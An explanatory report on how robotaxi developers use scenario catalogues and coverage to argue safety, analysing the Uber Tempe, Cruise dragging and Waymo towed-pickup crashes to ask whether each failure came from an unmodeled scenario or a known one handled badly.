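# Whether robotaxi failures came from unmodeled scenarios or from known scenarios handled badly

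## How scenario catalogues support safety claims, and what counts as unknown

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that replace the human driver. Before removing the human driver, a developer has to show that the vehicle is safe enough, which industry standards define as the absence of unreasonable risk. Makers of driver-assistance systems have traditionally shown this by driving many test kilometers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) argued that this would cost too much for higher levels of automation and proposed testing deliberately chosen scenarios instead.

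A scenario is a described sequence of traffic events. A scenario catalogue is the set of scenarios that a developer or a standard lists for testing, in simulation or on a track. Coverage is the share of that catalogue, or of a defined space of conditions, that the developer has tested. A coverage-based safety argument is the claim that a vehicle is acceptably safe because it passed tests that cover its operating conditions.

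Robotaxis have nonetheless failed on public roads, and there are two broad explanations for any such failure. The situation may have been missing from the catalogue, in which case the developer needs a better way to find missing situations. Or the developer may have known of the situation and the vehicle still acted wrongly, in which case a longer catalogue would not have helped. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a situation can be known in general terms but new in its details, or known to a company's staff but absent from its software.

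### From operating conditions to a claim about risk

The argument starts from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the developer allows the system to drive. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the test programs that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, ran before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The ODD for that service included dense city streets with speed limits up to 30 mph and light-rail crossings, but no roundabouts. Waymo's older suburban service around Chandler, Arizona, had roundabouts and speed limits up to 45 mph.

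An ODD states where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) treats this as a gap in current practice. It proposes generating families of scenarios by combining the conditions in the ODD with a list of required behaviors, such as a lane change or an unprotected left turn.

Waymo's engineers similarly combined types of road user, positions, traffic controls and maneuvers, then removed combinations that the ODD excluded or that could not produce a conflict. They checked the rest against crash databases and recordings of ordinary human driving. To move from the suburbs to San Francisco, they also measured how the areas differed. Their vehicles met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and a group of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds was 50 times as likely in San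 Francisco as in Chandler. They therefore wrote new scenarios, including one in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd and another in which someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. The final set held over 13,000 scenarios.

In the textbook version of the argument, the developer next weights each scenario by how often it occurs, so that an everyday merge counts more than a once-in-a-decade event. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo's collision avoidance program does not weight its scenarios by probability, and that its purpose is to check a representative range of abilities. Waymo estimates collision rates by a separate method.

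The candidate software then drives through each scenario in simulation, mostly with sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track. Staff repeat about 70 scenarios on a real track with soft dummies to check that the simulation errs on the cautious side. Waymo compares the ADS with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, counting all collisions and, separately, those likely to cause serious injury. The ADS has to do at least as well as the model within each of 35 groups of related scenarios. A group can pass even if the ADS does worse than the model in some of its scenarios, because Waymo considers it impractical to outperform the model in every variation.

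The last step is to infer residual risk, the risk that remains after all testing and fixes, from the test results. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk a system imposes on society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. Scenario tests measure microscopic risk. To estimate macroscopic risk from them, a developer also needs to know how often each scenario arises and what happens in situations it never listed.

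Waymo also says that its program covers only conflicts that another road user starts while the vehicle's sensors are working. The program excludes any second collision that results from the vehicle's own evasive maneuver. Waymo uses other methods to address sensor faults and search for unfamiliar situations, including hazard analysis and replaying recorded driving with new software.

### Three levels of description

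Whether a catalogue contains a situation depends on how detailed its descriptions are. Menzel and his co-authors distinguished three levels of detail, which are now in common use.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car driving behind a truck in the right-hand lane of a curved, two-lane stretch of motorway. Experts use it to discuss hazards early in development. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, and gives each a range. The ranges may carry probability distributions, which can include information about frequency. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Only concrete scenarios can become tests, and an engineer must first add what the vehicle ought to do. Historically, these types of scenario developed in nearly the reverse order. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated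 Driving* (2025) traces concrete scenarios to the needs of simulation and describes logical scenarios as an extension that let engineers sample many concrete ones.

A small example in *SceML* (2021), a paper on a graphical language for scenarios, shows how quickly the number of concrete scenarios grows. The functional scenario is a car turning right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street. The logical scenario has three ranges: a lane width of 2.5 to 3.5 meters, a car speed of 1.0 to 2.0 meters per second and a bicycle speed of 0.8 to 1.2 meters per second. Sampling each range in steps of 0.1 gives 11 × 11 × 5, or 605, concrete scenarios. Adding one parameter with ten values raises the total to 6,050, still without specifying darkness, rain, parked vans or a second cyclist.

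Developers therefore test representative scenarios. For example, Waymo's engineers judged that when a car pulls out of a driveway in front of the ADS, the road's third, fourth and fifth lanes would make no difference, but parked vehicles that block the view might. Any claim of coverage above the concrete level depends on many such judgments. A wrong one leaves a combination of familiar elements untested, even though that combination counts as covered at the functional level and is new only at the concrete level. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that how many combinations are enough remains an open research question.

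### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm from a vehicle in which nothing has broken. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic malfunctions. Analyses of robotaxi failures rely on two terms from ISO 21448. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in what engineers designed or trained the system to do. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behavior. For example, a pedestrian detector that has never trained on people in a certain kind of clothing has a functional insufficiency. It stays harmless until someone dressed that way steps into the road, which is the triggering condition.

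The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, as Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, set out:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The aim is to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. When engineers discover a dangerous situation, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. According to Betschinske and colleagues, developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios in area 2 by verifying components and the whole system against them, while for the unknown ones in area 3 the standard recommends exploration on real roads and long-term fleet testing. The standard also requires monitoring after release.

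Waymo has disclosed part of its own area 3. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each showing what might have happened if a test driver had not taken over. The scenario database did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Because the cases were selected near-failures, this figure does not measure the share of ordinary driving that the catalogue missed. Of the 106, 46 involved vehicles making a common manoeuvre, leaving a parking spot or driveway, "in novel ways".

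Whether a scenario is unknown also depends on whose knowledge is meant. Madala and Do distinguish what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle and to a single machine-learning model inside it. They also separate unknown unknowns, which lie outside that party's knowledge, from unknown knowns, which lie within it but go unrecognized at the moment. An unknown known arises when a model identifies a pedestrian in one camera frame and misses her in the next. Another arises when a vehicle disregards a correct lidar reading (lidar measures distance with laser light) because its software ranks the cameras higher. Either can happen without a gap in the engineers' catalogue. For coverage, the relevant knowledge is the developer's, so a scenario counts as unmodeled if no catalogue entry described it before the failure.

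### What a coverage figure leaves out

A simple sum puts the pieces in one place. Let R be the chance that the vehicle fails in an encounter picked at random from its driving. Then

R = Σ p_i r_i + p_U r_U

Here p_i is the share of encounters that belong to known type i, and r_i is the chance of failure in an encounter of that type. The sum runs over all known types. Similarly, p_U is the share of encounters that belong to no known type, and r_U is the chance of failure in those encounters. The shares, including p_U, add up to one. The formula does not account for how severe failures are; a fuller version would multiply each term by its severity.

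A developer that reports 100% coverage has run tests for every known type. That figure does not measure p_i, because each type counts once whether it arises hourly or once a year. It does not measure r_i either, because a system can fail a test that has been run, and a pass is informative only if the simulation resembles the road and the pass mark is right. Coverage also does not measure p_U or r_U, because it is calculated only from types in the catalogue.

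Suppose, using invented numbers, that known types make up 99.9% of encounters and the vehicle fails in one in a million of those, which contributes about one failure per million encounters. If the remaining 0.1% are unknown types and the vehicle fails in one in a thousand of them, they add another failure per million. Now suppose that engineers have misjudged one known type, which accounts for one encounter in 10,000, and that the vehicle fails in one in a hundred of these. This adds one more failure per million. The three contributions are the same size, and coverage is 100% throughout, so engineers could not tell from a crash count alone which source of failure to work on.

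*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety arguments, also separates residual risk in known scenarios from residual risk in unknown ones. Adding the two is a way to organize the risks, and nobody should expect a developer to put numbers on them. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo write that a fully quantitative total of risks from different sources is "not currently achievable".

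Their paper also shows that Waymo bases its case on more than coverage, listing twelve criteria for approving a release. One combines the coverage of foreseeable scenarios that have high injury potential with the rate at which new ones turn up; that rate is indirect evidence about p_U. Another compares predicted collision rates per million miles with a human benchmark, and a third requires continuous monitoring in the field. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that monitoring is needed in any case, because developers cannot foresee every situation and uncertainty about an open world never falls to zero.

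### The Tempe crash of 2018

An early fatal crash shows why failures need more categories than "unknown" and "known but mishandled". On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a developmental ADS, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. Because the car was a prototype, the crash doesn't indicate how current robotaxis perform.

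The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk contributed. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also reconstructs what the software did.

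Radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle. The label then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" before changing to "bicycle". It was never "pedestrian". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighboring lane. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS detected the "bicycle" in the car's path. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to guard against false alarms, and not to use maximum braking when that could only soften a collision.

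The NTSB found that the design of Uber's automated driving system made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's engineers had not modeled this scenario, although people at the company knew it occurred. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, their operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and the company trained operators to expect them.

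The omission was only partial, because the ADS could predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed movement if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it failed to do here. The crash therefore also involved a perception problem and a rule about braking, either of which could have mattered in a scenario that the catalogue did contain. Neither "unknown" nor "known but mishandled" covers both the gap in the design and these two faults. The most accurate short description is that the situation was foreseeable and known to the organization, but its engineers had not fully designed the system to handle it.

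### Five questions for every case

Five questions bring out these differences, and the same five apply to each of the later failures.

1. Was the situation named beforehand in traffic law, public catalogues or company records? Only documents and practices that predate the failure count, because almost anything looks foreseeable afterwards. In Tempe the answer is yes: Arizona's statutes dealt with crossing outside a crosswalk, and so did Uber's operator training.

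2. Had the fleet met it before? Earlier encounters, including harmless ones, give a developer the chance to add a scenario. A failure that recurs after the first report is hard to describe as unmodeled, whatever the catalogue held at the start.

3. Did the vehicle detect the decisive feature? This is the fact that should have changed its behavior. Uber's sensors found an object in good time and missed the decisive part, that it was a person on foot moving across the road.

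4. Which step erred: prediction, scoring, priority between rules, map, remote advice or operating limits? Scoring here means how the system or its tests rated an action. Remote advice comes from remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the vehicle on request without steering it. More than one step can err. In Tempe prediction failed first, and then a rule that put the avoidance of false alarms ahead of braking removed what was left of the margin.

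5. What did the remedy change? A new limit on where the vehicle may drive points to a different fault than a new detector or a corrected map. After the crash, Uber's software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed and no longer paused before emergency braking. It also left Volvo's own automatic braking switched on, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the crash data through the revised software and reported that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

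The fifth answer needs the most caution. Uber ran the replay itself and included other software changes, so the replay cannot show which change made the difference. Remedies can also be temporary patches, chosen for speed, that leave the underlying insufficiency in place. Still, retaining the tracking history helps with any object the software finds hard to label, not just jaywalkers, which is evidence that the fault was wider than one missing scenario.

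### What developers disclose about their catalogues

An outsider would have to read the catalogue to settle whether a situation was in it. Waymo has published a good deal about its methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that its virtual scenarios come from public-road logs, closed-course logs and scenes that engineers build from scratch. The 2022 paper adds counts, scoring rules and illustrated examples, which it describes as not comprehensive. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents Waymo's twelve release criteria in what it describes as a level of detail that no other developer had made public.

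None of these publications contains the catalogue itself. Favarò and colleagues also withhold the numerical targets and benchmarks because, they say, industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. They point to safety-case frameworks from two other developers, Aurora and Gatik, but a framework describes how an argument is organized and does not list the tests that support it. The taxonomy by Shinde and his co-authors, who work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, carries a disclaimer that it does not specify Torc's actual validation process.

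This limits what people outside a company can assert. They can fairly report that simulation covered a situation if a published example matches it or the developer has said it tested that situation. Otherwise, the claim is an inference from the size of the test program or how ordinary the event was, and it must be labeled as one. The claim that the catalogue lacked the situation is also an inference unless the developer or an investigator has confirmed it.

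Other records are easier to check. Traffic laws are dated. Investigators such as the NTSB can obtain a vehicle's sensor logs, as they did in Tempe. When a US manufacturer recalls its software, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, describing the defect, how the company found it and how it fixed it. Readers can use this report to answer the second and fifth questions fairly directly. But the manufacturer writes it for a regulator, and may describe a software defect without disclosing whether anyone had ever tested for it.

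## The Cruise pedestrian dragging of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Among the well-documented robotaxi failures, this one is the strongest candidate for an unmodeled scenario, since few test engineers would think to include a pedestrian thrown by one car into the path of another. But the sequence lasted about 17 seconds, and some of the automated driving system's errors in that time had little to do with how she ended up in front of the car.

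Most of the evidence comes from investigations that Cruise paid for. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with California's utilities commission. The report found that the company had failed to point out the dragging when it briefed regulators. An appendix contains a technical root cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. It gives timings to a hundredth of a second, but Cruise redacted long passages as confidential business information. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) describes Exponent as "known for working with defendants". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Koopman (2024) merged the timelines in the two documents and drew his own conclusions. He recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

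### From the green light to the impact

All times here count from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian, with a minus sign for anything earlier.

The two cars waited side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. Its lidar had detected the pedestrian at −38.3 seconds, and the ADS correctly classified and tracked her. At −7.9 seconds, after the cars' light had turned green, she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The ADS predicted that she would clear the Cruise car's lane before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating. By Koopman's reading of the speed graph, it went from about 5.5 to about 13.5 mph between her stepping off the curb and leaving its lane.

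She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. At −4.8 seconds, almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths that the ADS predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path was likely to conflict with the Cruise car's own route, but did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. The Cruise car moved slightly to the right within its lane and carried on.

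The Nissan struck her at −2.9 seconds, at 21.7 mph and without braking. The Cruise car was then doing 17.6 mph. She stayed on the Nissan for about 1.7 seconds, first on the hood and then tumbling to the roof, while it swerved left and then right. The ADS began to lose track of her within a second after the Nissan hit her. At −0.78 seconds she landed face down in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the car. The ADS last classified her correctly at −0.3 seconds. It had also detected that something occupied the space ahead, and at −0.25 seconds it began to brake and steer right. The car had reached 19.1 mph by then, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

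### Whether the car could have missed her

Exponent calculated that the ADS could have avoided all contact by requesting the brakes no later than −0.78 seconds. Koopman correctly concludes that the laws of physics did not rule out stopping in time. But she landed right at that deadline, so an ADS that waited for her to land would have had no time to perceive her and decide what to do, which took the actual ADS 0.53 seconds. To stop short of her, the ADS had to act on something earlier, most obviously the Nissan's impact 2.1 seconds before the deadline.

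Those 2.1 seconds are hard to reconcile with the statement in Exponent's own summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Cruise went further, announcing publicly that the car "unavoidably struck her". The calculation supports the weaker claim that the car could not have avoided her by reacting only once she was in its lane.

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a driver needs 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available. Adding the two times slightly underestimates the driver's chance of stopping, because a braking car covers less ground than one at steady speed. By Exponent's deadline, a driver who braked within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have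 stopped in time, but only the quickest drivers in its range would manage that. If a developer sets its pass mark at the performance of an attentive human, as Waymo's collision avoidance program does, a car could hit this pedestrian in simulation and still pass. The first impact is therefore weak evidence about whether Cruise had ever tested such a scenario.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent treats the car as a machine that can rely on its predictions when it speeds up toward a person in its lane, but compares it with a human who might also have missed the danger when it fails to foresee a collision beside it. The human comparison helps Cruise only up to the impact, because Exponent also concluded that an alert driver who felt the bump would not have driven on without investigating.

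### The second movement

The left front wheel ran over the pedestrian 0.23 seconds after contact. The car stopped at 1.78 seconds and moved off again at 1.83 seconds.

After any collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact came and how severe it seemed, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Pulling over has a sensible purpose, since a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise had also been heavily criticized for cars that blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design.

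The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it classified this collision as a side impact and ordered a pullover instead. Exponent traced the mistake to a blind zone. The software located impacts using the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand, and the tracking relied on lidar. The pedestrian lay so low and so close to the bumper that the lidar could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out toward the next lane, and the resulting track did not match her real position.

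The software's trouble recognizing her as a person made no difference at this point, because Cruise's collision protocol treated every object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, the industry's term for people outside vehicles. So the car moved off after what its software had recorded as a side collision with a possible person.

A map error then contributed to the dragging. The car was already in the outermost lane, with a bike lane to its right, which met the location requirement for a pullover. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the ADS rejected the spot and drove on to find a better one, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side the whole time. The ADS briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

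The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and at 3.8 seconds the traction control cut in. The left rear wheel was turning out of step with the other three, and at 5.8 seconds the accumulated difference put the ADS into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a malfunction, which triggered a stop. The car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. According to the blogger Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the system had flagged a failed wheel speed sensor. The car stopped because its software registered a fault, not because it detected the person underneath. Without that fault, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block in search of a parking place.

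Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore treats it as a case of functional insufficiencies, in which the system ran as built but the design was inadequate.

### The five questions, asked of three parts

Much of the disagreement about this crash comes from treating it as one scenario. A test engineer could describe it as three: another car throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane, two other road users collide nearby, and the robotaxi has hit something and must decide whether to move while a person is unaccounted for. The answers to the five questions differ for each scenario.

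| | Pedestrian thrown from another car | Collision between two other road users | Moving off with a person unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did documents name it beforehand? | None made public | Yes, in general terms: traffic law covers drivers who hit pedestrians | Yes: Cruise's protocol had a stay-put response |
| Had the fleet met it before? | No known case | Not disclosed | No known case, though the software had been in use for two years |
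| Did the car detect the decisive feature? | Late and on and off | Yes: it tracked both parties and predicted their paths | It detected the contact but misplaced the person |
| Which step erred? | Tracking | Prediction and planning | Locating the impact, the map, and a rule that let the car move without remote advice |
| What did the remedy change? | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | The collision software, so that the car stays put |

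The case that the thrown pedestrian was an unmodeled scenario is fairly good. Quinn Emanuel repeats Cruise's statement that this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. NHTSA, the federal regulator, later reviewed a larger set of company reports. Its *ODI Resume* (2025), a two-page summary that closed the investigation, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five collisions and three injuries. The summary does not reconcile this count with Cruise's statement, but it also does not mention any other pedestrian thrown by another vehicle.

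How new the situation was also depends on how broadly it is described. For the Cruise car, the throw mattered less than its result, a person in the lane 21 feet ahead with under a second's warning. Koopman points out that the pedestrian might have seen the Nissan coming and run back toward the sidewalk, across the Cruise car's path. That would have been an ordinary event requiring much the same response, and Waymo's published examples already include a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd. However, a tumbling body is harder to recognize than a running one, and recognition did fail here. "Untested combination" is probably the better label for this part, but that is an inference because Cruise has not published its catalogue.

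The collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian is much harder to call unforeseeable. Drivers hit pedestrians often enough that California has rules about it, and the police cited the Nissan's driver for failing to yield. The ADS also had the information it needed to recognize the developing danger. Koopman lists the signs: a person had stopped in a traffic lane, a car had hit her, and that car had then braked hard.

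The case for braking is much stronger after −2.9 seconds, when the car in the next lane hit the pedestrian, than at the earliest of these signs. People often stand between lanes in San Francisco, and a robotaxi that braked hard for each of them would be a nuisance and might cause rear-end crashes. Uber had accepted a similar trade-off in Tempe when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms. But a car rarely hits a person in the next lane, so a rule to slow down whenever it happens would have almost no effect on ordinary driving. The fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the design made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk. In both cases the event was foreseeable and the sensors had detected the people and vehicles involved, but the software had no adequate way to use that data.

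Earlier, the car had accelerated while a pedestrian was crossing its lane. Koopman argues that this potentially broke a California rule under which a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and "shall reduce the speed of the vehicle". The rule also allows "any other action" necessary to protect the pedestrian, and she was clear of the lane before the car got there, so a violation is not certain. Still, the extra speed left less room to respond to whatever happened next. A pedestrian crossing against the signal is a basic test case for any city robotaxi, so if the acceleration was wrong, the software scored or prioritized its options badly in a known scenario.

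The car's second movement, the pullover, is the clearest case of a known scenario handled badly. Cruise said in its recall filing that the pullover was not "the desired post-collision response". Its protocol already called for an emergency stop after the car hit a person head-on, but the car didn't make one because it had misjudged where the impact occurred. Cruise also defined the defect without mentioning a second vehicle. The error could follow a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground" in the car's path, which would include someone who had tripped in a crosswalk.

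Besides the two wrong inputs, the blind zone and the map label, Cruise had chosen to let the car drive off on its own one-twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone had confirmed where the person was. Koopman argues that a system of this kind has to tolerate map errors, because they are inevitable, and that a car which has hit something should wait briefly for remote assistance even if it blocks the road. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, when the car was already moving. In notes from an internal Cruise interview, one of them recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood". A short wait might therefore have been enough, but Quinn Emanuel could not interview these operators to check their accounts, and 20 minutes after the crash Cruise's incident team still rated it a minor collision.

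Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the incident, wrote only that the maneuver had increased the risk of further injury and may have injured her further.

### "Edge case" and "insane hypothetical"

Cruise's staff thought nobody could have planned for the crash. In a talking point for their first meeting with NHTSA, they wrote that it "would not be reasonable to expect" the Nissan to hit the pedestrian and send her over its roof into the Cruise car's lane. They met with the DMV an hour later. In messages about that meeting, which Luu transcribed, Cruise's deputy general counsel complained that officials seemed to expect the car to predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake accordingly. A vice president for government affairs replied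 that the officials "tend to ask insane hypotheticals", and the lawyer agreed.

Koopman thinks the phrase refers to the difficulty of tracking the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, but the messages are about whether a robotaxi should anticipate collisions between other road users. That makes the remark harder to defend, because such collisions are the foreseeable part of the crash, and the car's predicted paths had pointed to one almost two seconds before it happened.

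Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". He was responding to his safety and engineering teams, who had asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its ability to detect pedestrians underneath a car or outside its immediate surroundings. Vogt and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the fleet's overall record. Earlier that day, Vogt had also suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. His colleague suspected that it would have stopped without hitting her. The colleague may well have been right, but the simulation would have tested a standard scenario, a pedestrian standing in the car's own lane, rather than the one in which the Cruise car failed.

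Koopman replies that developers' subjective judgments of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He writes that calling an event unreasonable does not change that it happened and will not prevent the next one. The disagreement is partly about where the analysis should start. Cruise's staff started from the sequence of events, and any sequence becomes improbable once it includes enough detail. Hazard analysis starts from the harm, such as a car driving with a person beneath it, and works back to the conditions that would allow it. An engineer working that way can find the hazard without imagining the Nissan, by noticing that the lidar cannot see the ground just ahead of the bumper and that the car may move by itself after hitting someone.

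This looks easier in hindsight than it was, and Vogt's point about rarity has some merit. How often an event recurs is relevant to whether a company should ground its whole fleet immediately, but much less relevant to whether the design was sound.

### The recall and the estimate of recurrence

Cruise recalled its driverless software on November 2, 2023. The recall covered all 950 copies released since October 2021, and Cruise estimated that every one had the defect. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, which Cruise reported would have kept the car stationary on October 2. The filing does not specify whether the update improved how the software locates an impact, corrected the map, or prohibited movement after any collision with a possible person, each of which would imply a different diagnosis. The filing also reports no change to how the car responds to a collision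 in the next lane.

In the same filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. It reached this estimate after about three weeks of reviewing past driving data and simulating comparable situations. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the version on NHTSA's standard form, ends just before this figure and refers readers to the attachment.

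The range is wide, and one crash does little to narrow it. Cruise's cars had driven roughly five million miles. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision would be about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. The estimate also combines how often the situation arises with how often the software fails in it, so it does not show whether the situation was rare or the software usually handled it correctly. It applies only to the car's behavior after a collision, not to how often another driver might knock someone into a robotaxi's lane.

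Cruise's engineers arrived at the number using driving records and simulation, both of which a robotaxi developer has before any crash. They could have done the same analysis before the accident, but they learned what to look for from the accident.

There is no public record of how the update performed in driverless service. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were appropriately cautious around pedestrians in general. It closed the case in January 2025, saying that the recall addressed the behavior after a collision and that Cruise had ceased operations. The agency noted that the car had taken avoiding action in all five pedestrian collisions, but it did not say whether the cars had been cautious enough beforehand.

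## Waymo's collisions with a towed pickup, a utility pole, and gates and chains

Between February 2024 and May 2025, Waymo filed three recalls because its driverless cars had hit a towed pickup, a utility pole, and gates and chains. Nobody was hurt in these collisions. By June 2026, Waymo had filed six recalls in all, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

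Whether these three situations count as known depends on how specifically they are described. Each recall has a short public summary by NHTSA and a longer one by Waymo. NHTSA wrote in one summary that the software could mispredict "the movement of a towed vehicle", and in the next that it could "fail to avoid a pole or similar object". Any test engineer would include towed vehicles and poles in a catalogue of scenarios. Waymo describes the same events much more narrowly, so they seem like situations that hardly anyone would list.

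### A pickup towed at an angle

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while driving straight along a center turn lane. The pickup was angled into the travel lane on its right. At 10:25 a.m., a driverless Waymo car heading south at 35 mph struck it with its front left corner, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-7013* (2024), one of the crash reports that NHTSA requires from robotaxi companies. The tow truck did not stop. Waymo's *Report 30270-6878* (2023) describes a second collision at 10:27, when the tow truck was heading east with the pickup still at an angle. Another Waymo car hit the pickup at 23 mph, also with its front left corner.

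A towed vehicle normally swings into line behind the vehicle pulling it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the pickup did not do so because its rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle applied". On a pickup facing backwards, the rearmost axle is the one that steers. If its wheels are turned, they keep pushing the pickup to one side as it rolls. The ADS mispredicted where the pickup would go next. Waymo has not published the predicted path, but the ADS most likely expected the pickup to fall in behind the tow truck and clear the lane.

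An engineer could describe this scenario at three levels of detail. At the first, it is a towed vehicle ahead, which is ordinary traffic. At the second, it is a towed vehicle that intrudes into the next lane, which is less common but easy to foresee, since loads and trailers often stick out. At the third, it is a truck misusing a turn lane while towing a pickup backwards with the pickup's wheels turned, which no one may have thought of before that morning. Waymo wrote its defect description at close to the third level, and at that level the situation was probably unmodeled. At the second level, it was a known kind of hazard, and the sensible response was simple because part of the pickup was already in the Waymo car's lane.

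### What the second collision adds

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the two collisions, because the second car, on a different heading and at a different speed, made the same mistake as the first. If one human driver misjudges an odd tow, the next may well give it more room, but Waymo's cars do not vary in this way. Waymo estimated that all 444 vehicles in the recall had the defect.

In the formula for overall risk, the share of encounters of this type (p_i) was tiny, but the chance of failure in each (r_i) may have been close to 1. Two collisions in two known encounters suggest this, although Waymo has not disclosed whether its other cars passed the tow truck safely. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the first collision changed how the second car drove two minutes later. Using the same software in every car also makes repairs easier, since one update corrects them all. Waymo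 began installing the fix nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024.

Waymo called such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare" and wrote that further analysis had confirmed this, but it published no rate. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports just over 10 million driverless miles to date. The two collisions involved the same tow truck, so they count as one event in estimating a rate. One event in 10 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one in 2 million miles to one in 400 million. Waymo may have had better evidence in its driving logs, which would also show unusual tows that its cars had passed without contact.

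Even if the claim is right, a larger fleet encounters rare events more often. By the second half of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that pace, an event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about every five weeks.

### Cruise's articulated bus

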